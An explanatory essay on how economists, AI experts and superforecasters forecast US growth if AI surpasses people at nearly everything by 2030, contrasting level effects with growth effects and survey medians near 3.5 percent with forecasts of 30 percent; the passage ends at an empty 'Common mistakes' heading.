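# Economic growth if AI surpasses humans at nearly everything by 2030: steady rates or a sudden jump

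## What the question asks

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces. The United States economy has recently grown about 2 to 2.5 percent a year, and its output per person has grown close to 2 percent a year for more than a century, a period that included the spread of electricity, cars and computers. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left the rest to people. The question is what would happen to growth if artificial intelligence (AI) could do people's work outright.

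Informed forecasters who make nearly the same assumptions about AI can differ about tenfold on economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked a panel of economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The panel's median forecast for US growth was 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, starts from a similar picture of AI and suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, a forecast that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites alongside several lower ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think there is about an even chance that widespread automation will bring growth of that order before 2100. An economy doubles in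 twenty years at 3.5 percent annual growth and in under three years at 30 percent.

### Output, its level and its growth rate

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. An economy that produces 100 loaves at $4 and 20 haircuts at $30 has a GDP of $1,000. Real GDP removes the effect of inflation. If GDP in dollars rises 5 percent while prices rise 3 percent, real GDP has risen about 2 percent (1.05 / 1.03 ≈ 1.02). Growth forecasts in this debate are nearly always for real GDP.

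The level of output is its size at a given date, and the growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Forecasters usually quote an annualized rate, the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total change. Karger and colleagues explained this to their respondents with two recent years in which US output grew 2.5 and then 2.9 percent. The annualized rate is 2.7 percent, since 1.025 × 1.029 ≈ 1.0547 ≈ 1.027². An annualized rate does not show whether growth was steady or came in a jump. Output rises about 17.6 percent in total over five years at 3.3 percent, and also over four years at 2 percent followed by one year at 8.7 percent. A forecaster who expects the late jump could therefore still give an annualized rate of 3.3 percent.

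Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined labor and capital, is economists' usual measure of technical progress. If hours worked and the stock of machines both grow 1 percent while output grows 3 percent, TFP has grown about 2 percent. GDP can also grow even when TFP barely rises, if a country builds more machines, as might happen in a country that builds robots by the million.

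The US baseline is 2.4 percent, the average annual growth of real GDP over the five years to the start of 2025. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. All these rates are for total GDP. With the population growing about half a percent a year, total growth of 2.4 percent is a little under 2 percent per person, which is the century-long trend.

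Small differences in the growth rate become large differences in the level of output if they last. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey, calculates that growth of 3.5 percent would bring US output to $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25 percent more than the $43.7 trillion it would reach at 2.5 percent. A gain in the level can also be converted into a growth rate. A study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the most prominent skeptics, implies a total gain of about 1.25 percent of GDP over ten years, if one takes the midpoint of its range as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* does. Spread over the decade, that adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth.

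### Three things that could jump

Writers on AI and growth use "jump" or stronger words such as "explosion" to mean a sudden advance in what AI can do, a sudden rise in the level of output, or a rise in the growth rate. Any of these can happen without the other two.

In *My AI Opinions*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander expects that in most cases superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. He argues that AI went from below a child's ability to expert level within a few years in many fields, and that the distance from expert to beyond the best humans is shorter. In chess and Go, machines took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. Alexander allows that shortages of computing power could lengthen the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. If his prediction holds, there will be a period when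 AI capability has jumped but output has barely moved, because most firms are still installing older systems.

Output can also rise to a higher level without a lasting change in its growth rate. For example, an economy that grows 2 percent a year might gain an extra 10 percent of output over five years as firms adopt AI that has existed for some time. Growth would run at just under 4 percent during those five years and then return to 2 percent, but output would remain permanently 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect. It can happen even if AI does not improve during those years.

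A lasting rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent is a growth effect. The level of output never jumps, but it is 2 percent above the old path after one year and 21 percent above it after ten. Faster growth doesn't need a leap in technology either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the computing boom of the late 1990s coincided with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in US TFP growth. Computers had been improving steadily for decades by then. For the first five years, the economy with the lasting growth effect is almost impossible to tell apart from the one with the 10 percent level effect, because both grow at about 4 percent.

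*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that speeds up research on AI software. It uses "explosion" only for a case in which the technology's growth rate keeps rising by a sustained proportion, which excludes a temporary rise or a move to a higher constant rate. The outcome depends on a single number, *r\**, which reflects how strongly better AI adds to research capacity and how much harder each further improvement is to find. In the long run, each extra percent of cumulative research changes the growth rate by *r\** − 1 percent. If *r\** is 1.2, one more percent of research raises a growth rate of 10 percent a year to 10.02 percent, and growth keeps accelerating. If *r\** is 0.8, the growth rate falls, and if *r\** is exactly 1, it settles at a constant. The paper also mentions a stricter meaning, a singularity, in which the technology level becomes infinite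 within a finite time. Both definitions describe a jump in AI capability, and whether GDP would follow is a separate question.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous value. Because output is compared with its previous peak, a rebound from a slump does not count. But a single year above the threshold is enough, so a one-time gain of more than 30 percent within a year would qualify, as would the start of a permanent acceleration. The definition covers the whole world, while the surveyed economists made forecasts only for the United States.

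### What "better than humans at nearly everything" means

The surveyed economists answered a question about the rapid scenario, in which AI can compete with and surpass the best human minds and workers by the end of 2030. Autonomous AI researchers take days, weeks or months to finish projects that used to take years. No freelance programmer, call-center worker, paralegal or bookkeeper outperforms AI. A single AI agent can write a prize-caliber novel, adapt it for film and negotiate both contracts, while other agents run the publishing house as well as a very competent chief executive. Robots can wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people.

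Karger and colleagues count AI as having a capability if some system can exercise it reliably and inexpensively. "Reliably" usually means at least as reliably as people who do the task for a living. "Inexpensively" means that the computing costs no more than paying a suitable 2025 professional for the same length of time. They also told respondents that the scenario describes capability, not adoption, since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work it can do.

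These tests are looser than they first look. The cost test covers computation, so a robot whose body cost a million dollars could pass it. The tests also set no minimum number of robots. One that can manage any kitchen is enough, although it would take far more than one to change GDP, and a hundred million would. Respondents only had to judge which of three descriptions (slow, moderate or rapid) a panel of experts would pick in 2030 as the best match. Rapid is the top category, so it also includes every world with more progress than it describes, up to AI far more capable than any person. Experts could also pick it if the robots lagged but everything else fitted.

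The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, which uses a different standard. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

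AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. An AI that did all office work at four times a human's wage, in a world without useful robots, would count as AGI under the panel's definition. It would fail the rapid scenario's cost test on every task, and few employers would replace staff with it to save money. AI that outdid people at research, programming and clerical work but fell short in a handful of office professions might still satisfy the rapid scenario, but it would not be AGI, because the panel's definition requires every such occupation.

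Other thresholds also leave out physical work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term AGI for systems that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. The AI company Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI." Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to mean a system that could automate AI research almost entirely, along with the scientific research that people can do remotely in most relevant fields. The omission is serious for forecasts of output because farming, construction, transport and much of health care are physical, so a date for AGI in any of these senses is not yet a date for the rapid scenario.

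### How likely the premise is

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, in answers that Karger and colleagues collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave it 12.6 percent. In April and May 2026, the median member of the expert panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

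Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited by Karger and colleagues, the median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2116.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects all this far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, they mean an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without it. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they also describe as being able to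 automate all white-collar work. That is a harder test than the panel's 90th percentile, and it comes more than twenty years earlier.

Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent. Their forecast could move back, since it moved this far on one uncertain estimate.

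A worse problem with the panel's dates is that its members have recently underestimated AI progress. In the spring survey, they predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but the panel's own forecast was also too low, so the economists' 14 percent now looks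 low.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it would exist. A better estimate of when such AI would arrive would therefore not do much to settle the argument about growth.

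## What economists and their critics forecast for this world

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth are for AI that helps with some office tasks. Economists have seldom estimated growth in a world where AI outdoes people at nearly everything, and the survey by Karger and colleagues is the best evidence of what they expect in that case.

### How the survey worked

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3 percent finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. After the team removed people who did not meet its criteria, 69 economists and 52 AI experts remained. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and research institutes. The team also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best written explanations.

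The team invited Nobel laureates and other prominent figures, but only 2 of the 69 respondents came from that group. Another 43 study growth and technology, and 24 study the economics of AI. The respondents were younger and more often European than the people invited, so the team gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the median growth forecast for the rapid scenario from 3.5 to 3.3 percent for the late 2020s and from 4.0 to 3.5 percent for the late 2040s, which suggests that experienced North American economists expect slightly less growth from AI than their younger European colleagues do.

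Respondents read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best human workers. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate scenario 47.4 percent and the rapid scenario 14.0 percent. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more.

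They then forecast growth, productivity, employment and inequality, both in each scenario and all things considered. For growth in the rapid scenario, they also gave an 80 percent interval, meaning they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below the range and a 10 percent chance of exceeding it.

Two features of the survey may have pulled the forecasts toward historical values. The page showed a chart of historical data next to each forecast, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. The team also flagged any growth forecast below −2 percent or above 30 percent as a possible typing error and asked the experts to review it, though they did not have to change it. Since 30 percent is also the usual threshold for explosive growth, the team in effect asked anyone who forecast explosive growth whether they had made a mistake. All the consistency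 checks together had little effect on the medians, moving the economists' rapid-scenario forecast for the late 2020s by only 0.2 points.

### Growth, productivity and work in the rapid scenario

For the late 2020s, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0 percent a year in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives 2.5 percent (0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3), which matches their all-things-considered forecast. That is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Still, the median forecast is only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario, where AI outdoes the best human workers, than in the slow one, where it writes decent literature reviews.

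The groups' median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differ more for the late 2040s, though none is near 30 percent. Economists expect 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent interval of 1 to 7 percent. Superforecasters expect 4.0 percent and the public 4.5 percent. AI experts expect 5.3 percent, with an interval of 2.3 to 9.3 percent, and a quarter of them gave 10 percent or more as their central forecast.

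According to Karger and colleagues, U.S. growth has not exceeded 3.5 percent over any ten-year period since 1992–2001. It averaged about 4.1 percent between 1951 and 1973, but the population was growing faster then, so growth per person in the rapid scenario could exceed that of the postwar boom. These economists therefore expect AI in that scenario to raise growth to roughly the level of the best decades of the twentieth century.

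They expect total factor productivity to grow 2.0 percent a year in the late 2020s and 2.5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with about 1 percent recently. Output per hour worked would grow 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, faster than total output, which makes sense if total hours worked fall.

The economists expect fewer people to work. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in early 2025. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecasts about 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, with an interval for 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent. An aging population would lower the rate anyway, and even in the slow scenario the economists expect 59.2 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between the two scenarios, or about 10 million people, to AI. The economists expect unemployment to rise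 only to 6 percent, since people who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed.

At 55 percent, most adults would still be in the labor force two decades after AI had surpassed the best workers. Even in this scenario, the economists expect people to use generative AI in only 62 percent of working hours by 2050. They therefore expect people to keep doing much of the work even when AI can do nearly everything.

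About 23 percent of the economists forecast growth of 5 percent or more for the late 2020s in the rapid scenario. This group's median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent for the rest. Economists who expect AI to raise growth a lot also tend to expect it to replace workers instead of helping them.

### Why economists expect so little

Karger and colleagues grouped the economists' explanations of their forecasts by theme. The most common theme was slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and one respondent noted that the typical manufacturing company needed 50 years to switch to electricity. Others expected that work still requiring people would hold back the rest. Many mentioned trade wars, climate change, an aging population and falling immigration, or shortages of energy,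 chips and data centers. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

Others worried that GDP would miss some of the gains. AI may make medical diagnoses cheaper, which would lower the measured output of medicine, and many uses of chatbots involve no payment. Several economists also pointed out that companies are spending heavily on data centers, so part of any rise in output per worker will be attributed to capital rather than TFP.

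A few economists took catastrophe into account. The instructions were to enter −100 percent if human economic activity ceased, and at least two respondents entered that as their low figure because they put the chance of a disaster that destroys most of civilization at 10 percent or more. Most economists did not consider catastrophe, since their median low figure for the late 2040s would otherwise have been far below 1 percent.

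Some of these reasons limit growth permanently, while others only delay it. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had fifteen years or more to adopt the technology. It can explain modest growth in both periods only if the total gain is limited and arrives gradually.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts emphasized scientific breakthroughs from AI, which they expected to outweigh the obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure by 2050, since it is unclear whether activity in outer space would count.

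### The years the questions leave out

The growth questions cover two five-year periods, from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030 and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, a year after the first period ends. The economists' 3.3 percent is therefore a forecast for the years before AI has to match that description, including 2025, which was mostly over when the survey opened. A respondent who expected AI to surpass most human workers in mid-2030 could reasonably have forecast ordinary growth for this period.

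The survey contains no question about growth from 2030 through 2044, the years in which a jump would be most likely. If output grew 15 percent a year for eight years in the 2030s and then slowed to 3.5 percent by 2045, the economists' forecast for the late 2040s would be exactly right. But output in 2050 would be more than twice the $54.7 trillion that Karger and colleagues calculate for the rapid scenario. They get that number by drawing a straight line between the growth rates forecast for the two periods, which assumes no burst.

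At least some respondents expected a temporary burst of growth. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, quotes an economist who wrote that AI would raise growth mostly while firms were adopting it. If they adopted it between 2040 and 2045, the economist wrote, growth might be much lower in the following five years. Another economist expected the effect on the level of output to be mostly complete by 2050. A forecast of 3.5 percent growth from either of them would not mean they expected AI to have little effect.

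However, other answers suggest that most of the economists did not expect a large burst of growth. The survey also asked about the level of median household income, which would still reflect a burst after growth had slowed. For the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecasts were $87,000 in 2030 and $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, compared with $80,610 in 2023. That is a rise of about 0.7 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. Households in the middle could miss out on a boom if the gains went to owners of capital, and the economists do expect labor's share of output to fall to 45 percent. But that fall is too small to keep median income this low if output, say, tripled, unless pay also became far more unequal.

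In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its separate expert panel a shorter version of the questions. According to Bayesian Investor, the long-run growth question in that version covered all of 2030 to 2050, including the missing years. The median economist on the panel still forecast only 4.0 percent growth for the rapid scenario, which would slightly more than double output in twenty years. If Bayesian Investor is right about the dates, the low forecasts probably reflect what economists believe and are not just a result of the years the original question covered.

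### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen estimates of AI's effect on growth published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year. In the other two, Korinek and Suh calculate growth of about 18 percent a year, and the GATE model from the research group Epoch AI produces 30 percent. Cunningham labels all fourteen as extra growth, but 18 and 30 percent are total growth rates. He also mixes total factor productivity, output per worker and GDP, over periods of five to twenty years. These differences are too small to explain the gap between estimates of 0.07 and 30.

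Assumptions about AI explain much more of the disagreement. Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, assumed that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and left out robots. Korinek and Suh assumed that AI could do every task within twenty years. Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

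Assumptions about what AI can do explain only part of the difference between growth forecasts. In the lowest estimate, Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks and that automating 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. He also assumed that labor costs on each automated task would fall by an average of 27 percent. Together, these assumptions raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. If AI could do every task, as Korinek and Suh assume, and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the gain would be five times as large, about 3.6 percent over ten years, or 0.35 points a year. Reaching double-digit growth would also require different assumptions about the share of tasks that firms find worthwhile to automate, the savings on each, and what happens to the money saved. Better AI would change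 some of these, but they also depend at least partly on economics.

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their respondents with a variance decomposition, which divides the variance of a set of numbers (how widely they spread around their average) among its causes. A growth forecast can be thought of as drawn at random in three steps. The first determines whether the rapid scenario happens, the second selects an economist, and the third selects a growth rate from the range that economist considered possible in that case. Each step adds some of the spread.

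For growth to 2030, 78.7 percent of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty about how fast the economy would grow even if they knew the scenario. Another 16.1 percent came from disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario. The remaining 5.2 percent came from uncertainty about the scenario itself, with 4.9 points from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would happen and 0.3 points from disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios were. Karger and colleagues compare the 16.1 percent with the 0.3 percent and conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

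The scenarios could have accounted for most of the variance in growth forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent in it and 2 percent otherwise. Another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent in it and 2.4 percent otherwise. If both are fairly sure of their figures, about 89 percent of the variance comes from the scenarios. The share is much smaller for the real economists because most of them think rapid AI progress would change growth little, so even strong disagreement about how likely it is has little effect on their forecasts.

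Results from the survey's separate expert panel support the same conclusion. The panel's median probability for the rapid scenario was 20 percent, twice the main survey's, but its median forecast for growth in that scenario in the late 2020s was slightly lower, at 3.0 percent compared with 3.3 percent.

The decomposition combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics. This can't matter much, since the economists' growth forecasts for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. By a rough calculation, the misclassified disagreement accounts for about two of the 16.1 points. Two people could also imagine different AI under the same scenario, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. In the written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions most often imagined better software and worse robots.

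A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030. One economist wrote that AI would probably plateau at some point, while someone else might expect it to improve faster every year after 2030. Both could choose the rapid scenario, and the decomposition would count the resulting difference in their forecasts for the 2040s as a disagreement about economics. The survey is therefore good evidence against Cunningham's view for the late 2020s, but much weaker evidence for the decades after that.

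### Forecasts of ten times normal growth

The idea that AI could raise growth about tenfold, to around 30 percent a year, predates the chatbot boom. Karger and colleagues trace the figure to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson and note that none of their groups forecast growth close to it. Erdil and Besiroglu later gave even odds of reaching the same threshold. The GATE figure comes from a model and depends on its settings. The model's lead developer, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

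McCluskey's answers to the survey itself are lost, but in February 2026 he answered equivalent questions for the expert panel. He forecast US growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80 percent interval of 11 to 85 percent. The low end of that interval is above the median economist's high figure, even in the rapid scenario.

These forecasts imply very different levels of output. Over twenty years, output would grow about 260-fold at 32 percent a year but only double at 3.5 percent. McCluskey's interval runs from 8-fold growth to more than 200,000-fold, so it implies a much larger economy but gives little indication of how much larger.

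McCluskey gave the rapid scenario a 49 percent chance and the slow one 3 percent, but these probabilities explain almost none of the gap between his growth forecast and the economists'. If the economists had used his probabilities and kept their own growth forecasts for each scenario, their overall forecast for the late 2040s would have risen from about 2.6 to 3.1 percent. McCluskey writes that, for him, the moderate and rapid scenarios differ only in how soon AI and robots replace most human labor, which he expects in the 2030s either way.

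His main argument on Bayesian Investor is that a larger population produces more, and that AI able to do human work is equivalent to rapid population growth, so the supply of workers would no longer limit output. He suggests that growth would instead depend on something like how fast factories can build robots, and that manufacturing can expand by well over 20 percent a year. He also objects to relying on past adoption rates, because a capable enough AI could found new companies staffed mostly by AI, which would compete with existing firms instead of waiting for them to change.

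McCluskey also cites Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* as one reason to think that growth is more likely to increase than to fall between 2030 and 2050. The paper treats economic history as a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate, so the steady growth of the past century could be one such period rather than a permanent rule.

McCluskey also has doubts about the sample. The team listed about 2,200 people at AI companies, and only 30 finished the survey. He suspects that those who see AI having the biggest effects were too busy to spend eight hours on it. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the economists' answers. The expert panel recruited people differently, and its forecasts were also far below his. Its AI experts' median long-run forecast for the rapid scenario was 6.0 percent.

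The obvious objection to such forecasts is that growth of 30 percent a year for 25 years would multiply output about 700 times, and it is hard to say what people would do with so much. One economist in the survey thought natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit sustainable growth to about 20 percent a year. Another gave 20 percent for a future of "material utopia" and added that such numbers become "somewhat meaningless." McCluskey replies that demand need not run out, since a few people with very large ambitions, such as colonizing other solar systems, could use almost any amount of output. He accepts that people may stop caring about GDP by 2050.

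The objection is much stronger against a 20-year average of 32 percent than against explosive growth, which requires only one year above 30 percent. Three such years in a row would only slightly more than double output, which China and other fast-growing countries have done in about a decade. A short burst is therefore much easier to believe than McCluskey's forecast, and it is also the kind of growth the survey's questions were least able to detect.

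The table lists the main forecasts in order of size. A plus sign marks percentage points added to annual growth, and the other figures are total annual growth rates. The published estimates are as Cunningham reports them.

| Forecast | Made | Period | Assumption about AI | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | Ten years | Affects 4.6% of tasks | +0.07 points (TFP) |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | Could replace up to a quarter of current work; no robots | +1.5 points (output per worker) |
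| Economists, Karger and colleagues | Oct. 2025–Feb. 2026 | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Their own expectations | 2.5% and 2.5% |
| Economists, Karger and colleagues | Oct. 2025–Feb. 2026 | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Rapid scenario | 3.3% and 3.5% |
| AI experts, Karger and colleagues | Oct. 2025–Feb. 2026 | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Rapid scenario | 3.7% and 5.3% |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Over about twenty years | Can do every task within twenty years | About 18% |
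| GATE | March 2025 | By 2035 | Can do most tasks within two decades | 30% (world) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | Before 2100 | Widespread automation | Even chance of 30% or more (world) |
| McCluskey, Bayesian Investor | Feb. 2026 | 2030–50 | Replaces most human labor in the 2030s | 32% (interval 11–85%) |

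## Growth rates and levels, and how they get confused

An economy that grows 3.5 percent a year for 25 years ends up the same size as one that grows 2 percent a year for 24 years and 47 percent in a single year. Forecasters who agree on how much AI will add to output can therefore give very different growth rates if they disagree on how many years the gain will take to arrive.

### The same gain at different speeds

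Suppose output would grow 2 percent a year without AI, and AI eventually makes it 50 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. If the gain arrives evenly over 25 years, AI adds about 1.6 percent a year (1.5^(1/25) ≈ 1.0164), and total growth is about 3.7 percent a year (1.0164 × 1.02 ≈ 1.037). If it arrives over ten years, growth is 6.2 percent, and over five years it is 10.6 percent. Growth then returns to 2 percent in every case. After 25 years, all three economies are the same size, about 2.5 times as large as at the start.

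The table applies the same calculation to other gains. Each figure is the annual growth rate while the gain is arriving.

| Total gain from AI | Over 25 years | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 2.9% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| 50 percent | 3.7% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Output doubles | 4.9% | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| Output rises tenfold | 11.8% | 28.4% | 61.7% |

Growth reaches the explosive threshold of 30 percent a year if a tenfold gain arrives over about nine and a half years, or a 50 percent gain over about 20 months. A gain of 27 percent or less cannot reach the threshold even if it all arrives within a year.

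In practice, gains do not arrive evenly. If half of the 50 percent gain came in two years out of ten, growth would be about 13 percent in those two years and 4.6 percent in the other eight. Alex Arnon's 2025 forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Cunningham summarizes, also has uneven gains, though much smaller ones. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. AI raises the level of GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

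### Both effects in one forecast

A forecast can include both a level effect and a growth effect. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) assumed that generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images, would make people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard rule for such estimates, multiplying the gain in one part of the economy by that part's share gives the gain to the whole economy, here 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6). In their illustration, the gain takes ten years to arrive, and productivity growth then returns to a baseline of 1.5 percent.

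They also expected AI to speed up innovation, because cognitive workers include the scientists who make discoveries and the managers who put them to use. Their most optimistic projection therefore permanently adds one percentage point to growth. The figures below come from compounding their assumptions, with the extra point starting immediately.

| Projection | Growth, years 1–10 | Growth after that | Total rise over 20 years |
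|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Level effect only | 3.2% | 1.5% | 59% |
| Level and growth effects | 4.2% | 2.5% | 93% |

During the first decade the level effect, a one-time gain of 18 percent, matters more because it adds about 1.7 points a year to growth. The lasting extra point of growth takes about 17 years to add as much to output, but after 50 years it has added more than 60 percent.

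Cunningham lists this forecast as 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is right for the first ten years. After that, the extra growth is 1 point a year. Extending the 2.8 points to 2050 would count the one-time gain two and a half times.

### What 3.5 percent growth implies about the total gain

A growth forecast also implies a total gain in output. Under the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, the US economy in 2050 is 25 percent larger than under their all-things-considered forecast of 2.5 percent a year. Karger and colleagues compare this gain with the growth in GDP between 2016 and early 2026. An economy growing 2.5 percent a year takes nine years to grow by a quarter, so on these forecasts, AI that surpasses the best human workers in 2030 would make the US economy as large in 2050 as it would otherwise have been in 2059.

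That understates the gain the economists attribute to AI, because their 2.5 percent already includes the AI progress they expect. In 2050, the economy in the rapid scenario would be about 41 percent larger than if it grew at the 2.0 percent that official and private forecasters typically project for the medium run, and about 52 percent larger than if it grew at the 1.7 percent they project for the long run. Those projections may include a little AI progress too, so the full gain could be somewhat higher. These totals all assume no burst of growth in the 2030s.

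Even 52 percent is not much for AI this capable. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected an 18 percent gain from chatbots that help people with cognitive work, and about 44 percent after 20 years once they included faster innovation. By their method, the economy would gain 25 percent if cognitive workers became about 42 percent more productive and nobody else's work changed. The comparison is rough because the method relies on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate only for small changes. But AI in the rapid scenario can do most cognitive and physical work. For the total gain to stay near 25 percent, most work would have to go on much as before, either because firms adopt AI slowly or because the tasks left to people hold back the rest.

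Karger and colleagues asked about GDP only as a growth rate, so we can't tell from the survey whether the economists would accept 25 percent if asked directly how much larger AI would make the economy. Many respondents seem to have started from the usual growth rate and added a point or two for AI. Those who did may never have worked out the total, and might find it too small for the world the scenario describes.

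The survey did ask for a level in its question about median household income, and the economists' answers did not show larger expectations than their growth rates implied. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario would raise income from work by about two thirds per person by 2050, even with the fall in labor's share that they expect, but they expect the median household to gain only 24 percent.

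There is also a psychological reason to doubt that they would. People tend to underestimate how fast steady growth compounds, and *Misperception of Exponential Growth* examines whether they know they do. A forecaster who expected a 50 percent gain over 25 years and forgot about compounding would forecast growth of 2 percent a year, when 1.6 percent would be enough, so the forecast would overstate the gain they had in mind. Economists probably make this mistake less often than most people. Overall, the evidence suggests that most of them would accept a total of this size, but it is indirect. A survey that asked half its respondents for the level of GDP and half for the growth rate would be much better evidence.

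### Common mistakes

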